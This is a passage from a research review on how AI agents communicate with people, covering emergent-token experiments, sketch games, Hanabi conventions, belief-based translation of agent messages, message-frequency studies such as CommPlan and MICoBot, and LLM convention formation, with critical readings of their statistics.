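- As the parent, the person saw one highlighted token, which stayed the same throughout the game, and searched for the child with the arrow keys.

Nobody told the participants what the tokens meant. The next table gives the average number of steps until the parent found the child or reached the 20-step limit.

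| Role of the person | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles together | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Child (sends the message) | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Parent (receives the message) | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |

The overall difference of 0.9 steps was statistically significant (p = .017), but almost all of it came from the games in which the person sent the message. In those games the difference was 1.45 steps, or 0.83 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. When the person received the message, the difference was not significant. The paper does not report the figures in the last row, which follow from the others if both roles count equally.

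Karten and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because people and agents search differently. An agent in the parent role goes where the token directs it, so a badly chosen token wastes most of the game. A person who receives a useless token keeps exploring. If this is right, the parent role is a weak test of comprehension, because people could find the child without understanding the message.

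The evidence for learning is mixed. Participants made decisions faster as the games went on, but Karten and colleagues did not directly observe any improvement in team performance. In the child role, the correlation between game number and reaction time was −.24 with prototype tokens and −.08 with one-hot tokens. Karten and colleagues take this as a sign that prototype tokens are easier to learn and demand less mental effort. Getting used to the buttons can't explain the difference, because it would speed up both groups. But someone who has noticed that neighbouring tokens do similar things can choose quickly without knowing exactly what any one token means.

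### A better code or a more orderly display

The agents used nine prototype tokens, each for a different patch of the grid. Unlike the other tokens, prototype tokens that were close together on the panel tended to stand for nearby patches. Karten and colleagues measured this by comparing the distance between pairs of tokens with the distance between the places they stood for. The r² was about 0.5, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one distance accounts for about half the variation in the other. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so their r² is zero.

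Even when the correlation is high, the whole panel may be rotated or mirrored relative to the grid. In one example from the paper, two tokens at the bottom right of the plot stood for places in the upper part of the grid, so a participant who read the panel like an ordinary map would have sent the agent the wrong way at first. But a few replays might be enough to work out the rotation, and that would help with all nine tokens at once, whereas the meaning of each one-hot token has to be memorised separately.

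One-hot tokens have no natural arrangement on a screen, so Karten and colleagues gave both groups the layout derived from the prototype tokens and shuffled the one-hot meanings across it differently for each participant. This rules out a neater screen as the explanation for a difference between the groups. However, the layout matched the meanings only for the prototype group, and it might have misled the one-hot group.

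The experiment lacked a control group that used one-hot tokens arranged by meaning. The one-hot agents also used their tokens for locations, so the researchers could have looked up each token's typical location and placed its button there. If people had then done as well as with prototype tokens, the benefit would come from the arrangement, which any code with known meanings could provide. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people send better messages when the arrangement of tokens reflects their meanings. Prototype tokens provide such an arrangement automatically, which is useful when nobody knows what the tokens mean, but designers who know the meanings could print the location on each button.

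The results also fit the theory about unequal mistakes. A person who picks the neighbour of the right prototype token still sends the parent to roughly the right area, whereas the neighbour of the right one-hot token could stand for anywhere. This could help teams from the first game onwards, even if people never learned the exact code.

### Sketches that resemble the thing itself

A picture needs no labels if it looks like what it stands for. In *Learning to Draw*, agents communicate this way. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, trained a sender to turn a photograph into a sketch of 20 straight black lines and a receiver to pick out the matching photograph. When training rewarded only correct choices, the sketches were useless to people. Mihai and Hare then added an auxiliary incentive that makes sketches resemble the photographs. A pretrained image-recognition network processes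 both the sketch $S$ and the photograph $P$, and the loss adds up the differences between its responses at several layers $l$:

$$L_{perceptual} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert \hat S^{(l)}_{hw}-\hat P^{(l)}_{hw}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat S$ and $\hat P$ are the normalised responses at each position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, and $w_l$ is its weight. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to shapes and parts of objects. When Mihai and Hare used only one of the first two layers, the sketches were unrecognisable. The later layers contributed most to making the sketches readable.

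Six people each played 150 games without feedback, choosing among ten photographs. Another six played the same games and saw the right answer after each guess.

| Sender's training and number of lines | Agent receiver | People without feedback | People with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, 20 lines | 100% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Task and resemblance, 20 lines | 93.3% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Task and resemblance, 50 lines | 100% | 37.2% | 42.8% |
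| Task and resemblance, every photo from a different class, 20 lines | 83.3% | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Task and resemblance, every photo from a different class, 50 lines | 90.0% | 38.9% | 41.7% |

With the first kind of sketch, people without feedback performed at about chance (10%), although the agent receiver was always right. The resemblance loss raised people's success to 38.3%. They picked a photograph of the right class 55.6% of the time, so many of their errors were confusions within a class, such as choosing the wrong ship. The loss reduced the agents' accuracy only slightly.

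Feedback made little difference. Mihai and Hare report a significant improvement only for the unreadable sketches (p < .0001), but a standard t-test on their printed averages and spreads, with six people in each group, gives a p-value of about .05. Even with feedback, people were right only 13.9% of the time, and most took between one and two and a half minutes per sketch. Mihai and Hare point out that thirty games per condition may be too few to learn such a code. The sketches for each condition also came from a single training run, and another run might have produced sketches that were easier or harder for people to understand.

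### Agents trained with many partners

Agents that practise with only one partner can settle on private habits, even if they send ordinary words. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, tried to prevent this by giving each agent many partners. Speakers and listeners first learned from 5,000 human captions. Training then repeated three steps:

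1. A "meta-speaker" practises with a collection of past listeners, and a "meta-listener" with a collection of past speakers. Both learn to adapt quickly to any of them.
2. The newest ordinary speaker and listener practise with these meta-agents, which pushes them towards new behaviour.
3. The ordinary agents go back to the human captions to refresh their language, then join the collections.

Each collection holds up to 200 agents. New partners keep arriving, whereas the members of a fixed population can all gradually adopt the same private habits. After training, the meta-speaker's captions scored 29.3 on BLEU, compared with 24.2 for an agent that had learned only from the training captions. In a variant with 2,000 captions instead of 5,000, agents without any human language communicated most successfully with each other but scored about zero on BLEU.

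In the human tests, 45 students played as speakers and listeners. Each kind of agent speaker played 1,000 games with human listeners, and each kind of agent listener played 400 games with human speakers. The students did not know whether their partner was a person or an agent, and they never played two games in a row with the same agent. This kept them from learning an agent's odd conventions, such as always calling cats onions. The experiment therefore measures how well people and agents understand each other without adapting, which they must do at first contact in ad hoc teamwork.

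In both roles, the new agents did better with people than agents from any rival method, including alternating self-play with human examples and seeded iterated learning, two earlier remedies for language drift. Pairs of human players still did better. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in a game where speakers described English sentences in German. The methods ranked the same, but this comparison used only 100 messages.

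The results from games in which people wrote the messages call for some caution because the researchers filtered those messages. They showed each student's message to five other students and discarded it unless at least four of the five games ended the same way. They also dropped messages whose wording overlapped too little with the original caption. This second filter kept the sentences most like the agents' training data, so the agent listeners probably faced easier language than people would normally use. It doesn't affect the games in which agents spoke and people listened, which are more relevant to whether people can understand agents' messages.

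### Conventions in Hanabi

Teammates can also communicate through ordinary moves, without a separate message channel. The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of a limited number of hints to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team tries to play the cards of each colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

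In Hanabi, hints are scarce, so experienced players give them a second meaning. A pair might agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep this card". The opposite convention works just as well, but two players with different conventions will soon make the three wrong plays that end the game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

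Rule-based agents avoid this problem by following conventions that people already use. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average score for such agents playing with people was 15, compared with 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site. It also reports that people considered rule-based agents better teammates, even though learned agents had become slightly stronger players.

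A learned agent can also take its convention from a sentence. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, first wrote an instruction, for example that the agent should play a card when its partner names the card's colour. GPT-3.5 then judged which moves fitted the instruction, given the partner's last move. During training, the agent chose the move

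$$a^* = \arg\max_a\big[Q(\tau,a) + \lambda \log p_{LLM}(a)\big]$$

where $Q(\tau,a)$ is the reward the agent expects from move $a$ after everything it has observed, $\tau$, and $p_{LLM}$ is higher for moves that GPT-3.5 approved. The weight $\lambda$ sets the influence of the instruction. The instruction breaks the kind of tie between equally good conventions that Other-Play leaves open. The colour version, the number version and an uninstructed agent all scored about 24 in self-play, so following an instruction cost almost nothing.

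Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with the uninstructed agent, one with an instructed agent without knowing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score (± standard error) | Games lost to three wrong plays |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
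| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The instructed agents were no easier to play with than the uninstructed one until people read the instruction. Training an agent on a convention that can be put into words was therefore not enough for people to guess it. Most of the gain came from having fewer games end in three wrong plays. Without those games, the average scores work out to 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8.

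The experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with a description of the uninstructed agent's habits. That agent used both colour and number hints to mean "play", so any description would have been longer and less exact. The instruction probably helped both by making the agent's behaviour simple enough to describe and by providing the description.

More recent Hanabi studies have focused on what people think of their partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds each with another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The researchers used data from this and two other studies to develop rating scales for cooperation. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) computed measures from games between agents,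 then selected some of them to play with people. Such ratings depend partly on what people know beforehand. Hu and Sadigh's participants found the same kind of agent easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy once they had read its instruction.

### Translating a code after training

An instruction explains a convention once, before the game. Another approach leaves the agents' code alone and translates each message as it arrives. The difficulty is that no bilingual texts exist from which to learn the translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, solved this by comparing what messages lead a listener to believe. The belief that a message $z$ creates is the probability of each possible situation of the speaker, $x_a$, given the message and what the listener sees, $x_b$:

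$$\beta(z,x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

The mismatch between an agent's message $z$ and a human phrase $z'$ is the average divergence between the beliefs they create, over contexts in which the two messages are likely:

$$q(z,z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\mid z,z'\big]$$

To translate a message, the system picks the phrase with the smallest mismatch. It needs only recordings of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people. A more conventional translator would pick the phrase people use most often in the same situations, even if that phrase is uninformative.

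Andreas and colleagues deliberately based translation on the listener's beliefs rather than the listener's behaviour. In their example, one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another distinguishes only shapes with few sides from shapes with many. The listener has to pull one of two levers, depending on the size of the shape. A translator designed only to get the right lever pulled might translate "hexagon" as "few", because that word happens to produce the right choice. The team would succeed, but the listener would wrongly believe that the shape had few sides. In the terms used for human-agent teams, the message would be usable but not comprehensible.

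They also prove that preserving beliefs limits the loss in performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mismatch is at most $D$, and the listener always makes the best choice given its beliefs, then translation lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. This limit is 0.2 when $D$ is 0.02, but it reaches 1 when $D$ is 0.5 and then guarantees nothing.

In a driving game similar to Traffic Junction, Andreas and colleagues tested how well a listener could tell which of two situations a message came from. They simulated the human listener with a model fitted to recorded games.

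| Speaker and listener | Random translation | Conventional translation | Belief matching | Without translation, both using the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to model of a person | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Person to agent | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

Belief matching was the best method in both directions, but most of the information was still lost. In the driving game, the agents received translated messages from recordings of human players, who could not react to the agents. The pairs completed 67% of games with either belief matching or conventional translation, and 64% with random translation. Results were better in two reference games with colours and birds. The model of a person agreed with real people on 83% of judgments about colours and 77% of those about birds and driving, which makes it an imprecise way to detect a gap of seven points. No one tested the translations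 in live play with people.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* instead looks for rules in the messages. The program sorts pictures by a property such as shape, collects the messages about each group and looks for positions where all the messages in a group have the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in every group, since these carry no information.

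The researchers applied it to agents that described pictures of two shapes in messages of ten symbols. For one set of agents, seven of the ten symbols never changed. In the other three, 10-10-10 meant two different filled shapes. No pattern indicated the shapes' relative position, which was one of the three properties that defined each picture. A person relying on such agents would want to know about this omission, and a translator that always produces a complete sentence could easily hide it.

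ASRD can find only properties that someone listed in advance, and it works best on codes that are already orderly. The agents in the example chose the right picture only 23.5% of the time. Agents trained on photographs succeeded about 95% of the time, but their messages had almost no systematic relation to the listed properties. In at least one of these codes, a whole string of symbols stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding", so the extracted rules were effectively dictionary entries. The study did not test whether the rules help people understand or predict the agents.

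Translation works on existing agents and cannot reduce their performance with each other. Shaping a code usually means retraining the agents with an extra loss that may conflict with the task. But a translator can only choose among the phrases and properties it was built with, and it has to be rebuilt whenever further training changes the code. It also translates messages less reliably when their meaning depends on earlier ones, as in Traffic Junction. Andreas and colleagues simplified the calculation by modelling the agents' messages without the agents' memory. A code shaped to be orderly should be easier to translate, so the two approaches can be combined. No experiment has yet given people a shaped code, a translated code and a plainly labelled one in the same task.

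## Experiments that vary how much agents say to people

People can receive too many messages even when they understand each one. Karten and colleagues give two reasons to expect problems from frequent messages. The first comes from signal detection, the study of how people distinguish meaningful signals from noise. As irrelevant messages increase, people miss more of those that require action. The second comes from cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory. A large volume of messages can interfere with the transfer of information into long-term memory, so people recall earlier messages less accurately.

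Sending fewer messages should ease both problems but can create another. In Traffic Junction, a driver who gets only one message from a car has to remember where that car was and work out where it is now. An intermediate number of messages may therefore suit people best.

### Quality and quantity in human teams

Psychologists have long studied the same question in teams without machines. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, combined 150 studies of 9,702 teams. They classified measures of how clear and effective the communication was as quality, and measures of its volume as frequency.

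| How the studies measured communication | Number of studies | Correlation with team performance |
|---|---|---|
| All measures of quality | 78 | .36 |
| Elaborating on shared information | 11 | .52 |
| Sharing expertise | 12 | .44 |
| All measures of frequency | 51 | .19 |
| Frequency as team members reported it | 21 | .16 |
| Counts, such as the number of emails | 10 | .15 |

Communication quality predicted performance better than frequency did, and the difference was highly significant. Teams that communicated more still did slightly better on average, but this varied a lot between settings. Marlow and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the true correlation between frequency and performance lies between −.13 and .51, so in some settings the teams that talked more did worse.

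The meta-analysis could not test whether performance rises with communication up to a point and then falls. Few of the original studies reported how much their teams communicated on average, and they used different scales. One counted the meetings, calls and emails of the previous week, while another recorded whether the team met monthly or weekly. The data are also correlational. Team members rated their own communication in 94 of the 150 studies, and members of a successful team may remember their discussions as clearer than they were. These studies support the claim that the content of messages matters more than their number, but not the stronger claim that people in general do better with fewer messages. They also provide little guidance on agents that can send several messages a second.

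### Human drivers in Traffic Junction

Karten and colleagues varied the number of messages directly. They recruited 142 people online and removed 16 who did not finish. Each of the remaining 126 was to play 20 games as one of the cars in a junction where five to nine agents were already driving. As in the blind version for agents, participants could not see the other cars. The agents had learned through the Enforcers method to keep to a communication budget. One group of participants drove among agents with a budget of 1, which sent a message at every step. For the other groups, the agents' budgets were 0.5 and 0.3.

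A program that the researchers call a "ghost" agent translated the agents' tokens for the participant and sent messages to the agents on the participant's behalf. A single token could stand for several places, so the program put caution triangles on the cells where the sender might be. Because participants didn't have to read the tokens themselves, the experiment tests how often to update a person's map, not whether people can understand the code.

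| Budget | Participant's car arrived safely | Average progress through the junction | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| 0.5 | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
| 0.3 | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

With a budget of 0.5, failures fell from 25.4% to 19.9% of games. All-agent teams had done slightly worse with fewer messages, so the best budget for them may not be the best for a mixed team. The results don't show whether 0.5 or 0.3 is better for people, because the difference of one percentage point is well within the margin of error.

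The overall difference in success was statistically significant (p = .026), but the test appears to treat all 2,408 analyzed games as independent. They came from only 126 people, some of whom were presumably better drivers than others. By a rough calculation, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the outcomes of games played by the same person had a correlation of just over 0.01. The tests for progress (p = .005) and response time (p = .001) have the same weakness, which is probably more serious for response time because some people are consistently faster than others.

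The groups also worked with different agents, because each budget required separate training. The resulting codes differed in how distances between tokens related to distances on the road, so the triangles may have been more precise for some groups than for others. A cleaner experiment would use the same trained agents for every group and vary how many of their messages appear on the map. It would also include a group that receives no messages, to measure how much the messages help.

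### What response times reveal about workload

Karten and colleagues treat response time as a sign of mental workload. People responded fastest at middling message frequencies, so the response times form an upright U, although the paper describes an inverted one. The upright U fits their explanation that very frequent messages may overload people, while very rare ones are hard to keep in mind.

The workload explanation fits the success rates less well. Participants with a budget of 0.3 responded about as slowly as those who received every message, yet they arrived safely more often. If response time measures workload, something other than a lower workload must have helped them. Perhaps a map with fewer triangles makes people less likely to brake unnecessarily. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not report how often people braked.

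Response time is an indirect measure of workload, since people may also respond quickly when they have stopped checking the map or want to finish and get paid. Researchers can also ask people how demanding a task was, track their pupil size, or add a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light appears, and see how much their performance on it drops. Each measure has weaknesses, so a claim about workload is more convincing if several of them agree.

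In another experiment, more communication did not noticeably increase workload. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people work with a virtual robot on simulated search-and-rescue missions. The robot used one of four styles:

- It stayed silent.
- It told people what it was doing.
- It also explained why.
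- It adapted what it told people to time pressure and to how relevant the information was.

People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and the experiment found no evidence that messages or explanations raised their workload. Each participant experienced only one communication style, with about 18 people per style, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in workload. Explanations also made people rely on the robot more, which helps only if the robot is usually right.

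Verhagen and colleagues also measured situation awareness, here meaning how well people knew what the robot was doing and why. They paused the simulation, asked people questions and compared their answers with the facts. In missions where the person and the robot depended heavily on each other, only the robot that always gave explanations improved situation awareness compared with silence. These results need not conflict with those from Traffic Junction. One robot is easier to follow than five to nine cars, and explanations add information that people may need, whereas another position report may add little that is new.

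### Descriptions that get shorter with practice

The amount an agent communicates also depends on the length of its messages. People who talk about the same things repeatedly tend to shorten their descriptions. They might tell a first-time visitor to meet them "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", and the next time just "on the patio". Large language models rarely do this on their own. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models to do it in a repeated reference game. The training works as follows:

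1. Show four pictures to a speaker model and a listener model, and tell the speaker which one is the target. Both models also see the descriptions and guesses from earlier in the game.
2. Have the speaker write four different descriptions of the target, and record which picture the listener picks for each.
3. Find the shortest description that led to the right picture. Pair it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess, and mark it as the better of the two.
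4. Add one of the four descriptions, chosen at random, to the history of the game and go on to the next target. A game has 20 turns, so each picture is the target five times.
5. After several hundred simulated games, train the speaker to make the better description in each pair more probable.

The preferred description is

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u\,:\,l(u)=c} |u|$$

where $c$ is the target, $l(u)$ the listener's guess after description $u$, and $|u|$ the number of words. Suppose the speaker writes descriptions of nine, six, four and two words, and the listener goes wrong only with the two-word one. The four-word description then wins against all three others.

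This rule doesn't compare a description with earlier ones, so training doesn't directly reward the speaker for becoming briefer during a game. Descriptions get shorter because the shortest one that works depends on the shared history. Once "the dog asleep on a red sofa" has identified a picture, "dog on sofa" will often be enough to identify it again.

This method needs no recordings of people playing repeated games, but it still relies on human language. The models began with ordinary pretraining, and the listener also learned from human-written captions. Vaduguru and colleagues tested the method on photographs and tangrams, which are abstract figures made from a few geometric pieces. The speaker could not tell tangrams apart well at first, so the researchers trained its vision on human descriptions of such figures.

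People then took over as listeners, 65 for the photographs and 60 for the tangrams. Each person played one game with the new speaker and one with a comparison model, which was either a speaker trained only for success or a model without this training. They saw the right answer after every guess.

| With the new speaker | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in message length over a game | 41% | 29% |
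| Rise in listeners' success over a game | 15% or 16% | 27% |
| Faster responses by a picture's fourth repetition | 52% | 35% |

The paper gives both 15% and 16% for the rise in success with photographs. It is also unclear what the percentages for response time measure. They may be the change from a picture's first appearance to its last, in which case part of the gain would come from people getting to know the pictures, or the difference between the new speaker and one that doesn't adapt.

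A separate test avoids this ambiguity because it uses only the last appearance of each picture, when listeners had seen the pictures equally often with every speaker. People responded faster to the new speaker than to either comparison model, for both photographs and tangrams (p ≤ .001 in each case). However, response times included the time spent reading the description, so a shorter description would save time even if it were no easier to interpret.

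After playing with two speakers, participants answered a questionnaire about which one was easier and quicker to understand. They had no clear preference in the photograph games, although they had responded faster to the new speaker. In the tangram games, they preferred the new speaker to the model without this training.

### Why success or brevity alone was not enough

A speaker trained only for success was more accurate than the new speaker, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over a game. It was trained on pairs of descriptions, one that worked and one that failed. Successful descriptions counted as equally good whether they had five words or 25, so training didn't discourage the speaker from including extra details that might prevent a mistake.

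Training for brevity alone has the opposite problem, because it rewards shorter descriptions even when they mislead the listener. Vaduguru and colleagues tested a speaker trained this way only with model listeners. With photographs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected by chance with four pictures. People would probably have done badly too.

A speaker can also be brief without forming a convention, which requires it to keep using the same words. The measure of this was the number of words in each description that were not in the previous one for the same picture, so dropping words did not count as a change. The new speaker introduced few new words, and fewer as the game went on. When it shortened a message, it tended to drop small words such as "the" and "of" and keep the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The success-only speaker also reused its words, but it repeated whole messages.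 An ordinary instruction-trained model kept rewording its descriptions.

In 30 photograph games between people, 21 speakers settled on stable wording and nine kept changing theirs. Listeners took longer to respond to those nine. This suggests that consistency helps, but the nine also wrote longer descriptions, which could explain some or all of the slower responses.

The size of the effect depends on the model. When the researchers applied the same method to Pixtral, its messages to GPT-5-mini became only 13% shorter. The results also come from a setting where errors have minor consequences and the listener remembers every earlier turn. A person who joined the game late would see only the short descriptions. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that, outside such games, a model that recommends a product as briefly as possible might persuade someone by leaving out important information.

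### Deciding when a message is worth the interruption

A fixed message budget covers a whole task, but the value of a message can change from one second to the next. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built CommPlan, a system that weighs the value of each message against the disruption to the person. They tested it in a kitchen where a person makes sandwiches while a robot arm pours juice into four cups. The two share some work areas, so each can get in the other's way.

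The robot can announce what it will do next, ask where the person is going, or request that the person make the next sandwich in a certain place. At each moment it chooses between moving, waiting and speaking:

1. Estimate the goal. The robot watches the person's movements and works out how probable each destination is.
2. Predict the effect. A model estimates how the person would react to each message or movement.
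3. Weigh the cost. The robot adds the expected task reward, which falls with delays and collisions, to the negative cost of speaking.
4. Choose the option with the highest total. The robot has 0.3 seconds to plan before the next decision.

The reward for sending a message is always negative:

$$R_c = -\rho_a \exp\!\left[\left(1-\frac{t}{h}\right)\log \rho_b\right]$$

Here $t$ is the time since the robot last spoke, $h$ is the period during which another message would be especially disruptive, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ set the size of the cost. In the kitchen, $h$ was three seconds, $\rho_a$ was 1 and $\rho_b$ was 15. A message sent immediately after another costs 15 points. The cost drops to about 6.1 after one second and 2.5 after two, then stays at 1 from three seconds on.

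Unhelkar and colleagues learned part of the model of human behaviour from recordings of three people who did the kitchen task without any communication. They set the rest by hand, including a 90% chance that a person would answer a question. Fifteen other people then worked with the robot under CommPlan and two other policies. Under one, the robot never spoke. The other followed simple hand-written rules, such as asking a question when no destination had a probability of at least 35%.

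| Policy | Task score (higher is better) | Time to finish | Robot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 ± 24.4 | 95.4 ± 4.0 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 ± 19.5 | 98.7 ± 3.8 s | 4.4 ± 0.1 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 ± 11.2 | 88.4 ± 2.8 s | 5.4 ± 0.3 |

The robot using CommPlan scored significantly higher than both the silent robot and the one that followed hand-written rules, although it sent about one message more than the rule-following robot. The rule-following robot scored no better than the silent one. In this task, choosing a useful message at the right moment evidently mattered more than sending few messages. Neither completion times (p = .11) nor people's ratings of the robots differed significantly.

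Part of CommPlan's advantage may have come from the robot's movements. CommPlan planned messages and movements together, so the robot could ask a person to use one work area and then go to the other itself. The hand-written policy added messages to a movement plan made without considering communication. Isolating the effect of message timing would require an experiment that gave both robots the same joint planning.

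Other researchers use different signals to decide when an agent should speak. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga et al., 2020) describes an agent that estimates what the person believes and plans its messages accordingly. The agent was able to limit itself to relevant information. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kraus, Wagner et al., 2022) reports on a dialogue agent rewarded both for completing the task efficiently and for gaining the user's trust. An agent that speaks up at the wrong moment can lose trust even if its information is correct, and the ordinary task reward would not reflect that loss.

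van Zoelen (2019), in *Proactive Communication in Human-Agent Teaming*, trained agents in simulation to offer information without being asked, then had them work with people. In simulation, the agents learned to improve performance with very few messages. They kept these habits with people and learned some additional behaviours. People generally trusted the agents, but the kind of communication affected how usable they found them and how far they felt part of a team.

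### Robots that ask for help

When a robot cannot do part of a job, saying too little can cause the whole task to fail. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, present MICoBot, a household robot that discusses with a person who should do each step. Either side can start the conversation, and the person can refuse. The robot divides the remaining steps so as to keep the total cost low. For each step, it compares

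$$\text{cost of asking} = \frac{\alpha}{p}\,T_H \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{cost of acting alone} = T_R$$

where $T_H$ is the time the person would need and $T_R$ the time the robot would need, including a penalty for likely failures. The factor $\alpha$ makes a person's time count for more than the robot's, and $p$ is the probability that the person will agree to help. A language model estimates $p$ from the tone of the conversation so far.

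Suppose the person would need 20 seconds for a step and the robot 60, and a second of the person's time counts double. If the person is 80% likely to agree, asking counts as 50 seconds, which is less than the robot's 60, so the robot asks. If the chance is 50%, asking counts as 80 seconds, so the robot tries the step itself. The robot therefore asks a reluctant person for help less often, except with steps it is unlikely to complete itself.

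Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot controlled by a language model alone, in random order. Each person did one of three tasks, such as packing a gift box, and could sit on a couch doing their own work in the meantime. Teams with MICoBot completed 78% of the tasks, compared with 28% for teams with the other robot (p = .007), and 78% of participants preferred MICoBot.

MICoBot talked more than the other robot and was both more successful and more popular. It asked for help 2.9 times per trial, compared with 0.9 times for the other robot. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the other robot. After discussion, the share of help requests that people accepted rose from 55% to 86% with MICoBot, and from 70% to 75% with the other robot.

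But MICoBot had also learned in simulation which steps it could perform, while the other robot often took on steps that were beyond it. The result therefore shows the value of asking for help when it is necessary, but not how much MICoBot gained from estimating each person's willingness to help. MICoBot also did not always pick the right moment to talk. In one trial, a participant wanted to straighten the tissue paper in the gift box, and the robot kept talking about the lid and the ribbons.

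### Fitting the amount to the person

MICoBot comes closest to adapting the amount of communication to an individual, because its estimate of a person's willingness to help affects how often it asks. Yu and colleagues tested a version without this estimate, but only in simulation, with language models playing the people. In that test, the full system balanced success and human effort better. The experiment with real participants compared complete systems, so it doesn't show whether the estimate helped.

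The speaker trained by Vaduguru and colleagues also has information about the individual, since it receives every guess its listener has made. It could in principle keep its descriptions longer for someone who makes mistakes. The study shows that messages became shorter over a game, but not that the pace differed between people. To test whether the speaker adapts to individuals, the researchers could give it another listener's history and see whether people do worse.

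CommPlan responds to where a person is heading, but it applies the same penalties for interrupting to everyone. Verhagen and colleagues' adaptive robot responds to time pressure and relevance rather than to the person. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, the agent's planner evaluated whether each message was worth sending. None of these experiments tested whether tailoring the amount of communication to each person works better than using one well-chosen amount for everyone.

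Karten and colleagues suspect that people differ in how often they need messages, but their data cannot show whether personal budgets would help, because each participant experienced only one budget. Someone who did well with a budget of 0.5 might have done even better with 0.3. A first experiment could have the same people drive at several budgets, in random order, and check whether each person's best budget stays the same on another day. If it does, a second experiment could compare personal budgets with the best single budget for the whole group. It should also give some people a budget fitted to another participant. If they did as well as people given their own fitted budgets, the personal fit would not explain any improvement.

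## Studies in which people's responses train the agent's messages

In nearly all the experiments with people described so far, the agent had finished learning before anyone read its messages. Researchers recorded misunderstandings as failures, but the agent did not learn from them. A few studies instead train the agent on people's responses, so that a misunderstood message changes what it writes next.

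### Ratings, preferences, corrections and behaviour

People can respond to a message in several ways, which differ in how much extra work they need and in which failures they miss.

| Signal | What the person does | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Answers yes or no, or gives a score | A short interruption after each message | Misunderstandings the person doesn't notice |
| Preference | Picks the better of two messages | Reading both, and knowing what the system meant | Whether either message would work in use |
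| Correction | Explains the fault or writes a better message | The most time and thought | Faults that people can't explain |
| Behaviour | Carries on with the task | None for the person | Lucky guesses, and vague messages that people make up for |

A person who receives an instruction usually doesn't know the plan it was meant to convey, so they can judge whether the instruction made sense but not whether it described the right object. To compare two instructions for the same plan, someone has to see the plan, and Kojima and colleagues point out that seeing it isn't part of normal use. A judge who has seen the plan may also overlook a gap in the instruction that would confuse someone who hasn't.

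Corrections are the most informative kind of feedback. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* describes yes-or-no feedback as low-resolution and recommends written comments instead. In *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024), a language model did considerably worse with right-or-wrong feedback than with more detailed feedback, although the feedback came from a program rather than a person. In *Yes, this Way!*, Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2023) simulated a teacher that says things like "not this direction" while a follower moves toward a puzzle piece. Without these interruptions, the follower picked the right piece 13% to 73% of the time, depending on how the teacher first described it. With them, it succeeded 71% to 94% of the time. But this teacher knew which piece was the target and was correcting the listener. A person puzzled by an agent's message can say it was unclear, but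 often can't supply the message the agent should have sent.

People's behaviour is the easiest signal to collect because it takes no extra work from them. The CerealBar study is the largest test of whether this signal can improve an agent's messages.

### How the CerealBar system learns from a person's path

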